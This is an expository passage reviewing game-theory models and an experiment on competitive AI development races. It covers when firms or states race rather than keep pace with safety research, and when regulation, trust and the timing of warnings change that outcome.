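In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses a safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

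Starting level with safety research, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing forever when:

yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × profit growth

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, and profit growth is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits grow 10% a year and safety research moves at 40% of full speed, the risk has to reach 6% a year, which means about a 45% chance of disaster within ten years. The figure is so high because the firms in the model care only about losing their own profits. Companies that followed their interests would therefore accept far more risk than most of the public would.

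In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness helps because a firm can see its rival break an informal agreement and react. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once, so it can use what it learns only to decide how much to compromise on safety.

Trust also affects whether firms stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever happens. The firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but very probably stop if it is high. When trust is moderate, faster news of a rival's decisions can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

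Some executives describe their situation in similar terms. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements don't commit either man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do. If they are sincere, a way to check that rivals had stopped would achieve more than another warning.

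### When regulation helps

Governments can also change the payoffs by punishing developers who neglect safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when that would be worthwhile. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Careful developers work at speed 1, while those who ignore safety work at a higher speed, s, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

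When AI is close and the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, there are three possibilities for two developers:

| Risk of a setback | Risk if s = 1.5 | What developers do | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Cut corners, and do better on average | Harmful |
| Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | 33% to 78% | Cut corners, although all would do better if all were careful | Helpful |
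| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Choose to be careful | Unnecessary |

The lower limit comes from comparing a world in which every developer cuts corners with one in which every developer is careful. Cutting corners makes the work 1.5 times as fast, but developers keep their gains only if they avoid a setback. The group is better off cutting corners if 1.5 × (1 − risk of a setback) is more than 1, which means a risk below 33%.

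The upper limit is higher because a reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one, which averages to a quarter. A reckless developer averages three-quarters, before allowing for speed and setbacks. A developer therefore does better by being careful only if the risk is large enough to cancel both the extra speed and this threefold advantage.

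A 33% risk of extinction would be unacceptable, and the model does not imply otherwise. It measures welfare by the developers' average gains and excludes everyone outside the race. Han and colleagues found the same limits when developers shared the harm from a setback, but that version also excluded harm to the public. Including it would make regulation worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

Adding developers also strengthens the case for regulation. Regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which developers are careful without it, because one reckless developer can win the race.

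Han and colleagues also describe a "late" regime, in which AI arrives late. The final prize is so distant that developers care more about their earnings along the way, and most choose to be careful. Regulators may even need to encourage some risk-taking. "Late" does not refer to when developers recognise the danger, since they face the same known risk in both regimes.

An experiment casts doubt on whether people pay close attention to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a similar game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice added to that player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

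Raising it from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people took risks. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either, but their opponents' behaviour did. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safety, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would make an unsafe choice in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

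The analysis covered 338 people, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of opponents' behaviour and race position only after their planned tests had found nothing. Each setback also harmed only the player who suffered it. If leaders behave like these players, though, persuading them that p is 20% rather than 10% may achieve less than the two-player example suggests, and visible restraint by a rival may achieve more.

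### Does it matter when people learn of the danger?

None of these models compares a race in which the players learn of the danger early with one in which they learn of it late. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the models of Emery-Xu and Han, they know about it from the start. The results on early warnings concern whether labs trust and act on a warning, not when it comes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closer by modeling when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, but it does not model the timing of warnings. In its model, a state that is behind waits to deploy until it has caught up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or that the one behind is fairly weak.

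The two-player race can show why the timing of a warning might matter. Suppose the countries recognise the danger only after each has built data centres that are worth 30 if it races and nothing if it waits. Racing now gains a country 80 instead of 50, so the threshold rises from 12.5% to 20%. A warning that raised both countries' estimates of p to 15% would therefore stop the race before the data centres were built but not afterwards.

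But late evidence may be stronger. Suppose early theoretical arguments would persuade the countries that p is 10%, and a later accident would persuade them that it is 25%. They would race after the early warning and stop after the late one. So late recognition leads to a race when the countries' stakes have grown faster than the evidence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. A warning shot, such as an accident, may convince the players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but it hardly changes the pressure to win, and under some beliefs about the rival it increases that pressure. The paper proposes changing the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

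A version of the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han could test whether the timing of a warning matters. The researchers could tell half the pairs about the risk before the first round and the other half after the fifth, when some players would have fallen behind. If the late group then took more risks than the early group did in the same rounds, the delay itself would have had an effect. The risk should threaten both players this time, as it would with AI.

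For real companies, Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records of every dangerous capability that developers find. An oversight body would have to hold the records. Researchers would also need to know what rivals had planned before each warning, since a training run that began a week after the warning might have been scheduled months earlier. They would have to distinguish faster development from defensive steps, such as giving security experts early access to a model.

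The effect of close competition may be easier to study. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right about openness, companies should spend less time on safety tests when a rival's published scores are just behind their own. Researchers could check this across several dozen model releases if companies disclosed how long they tested each one. To measure trust, researchers could show the same evidence of danger to staff at competing companies, let a random half rerun the tests, and record which half was more willing to delay a release.
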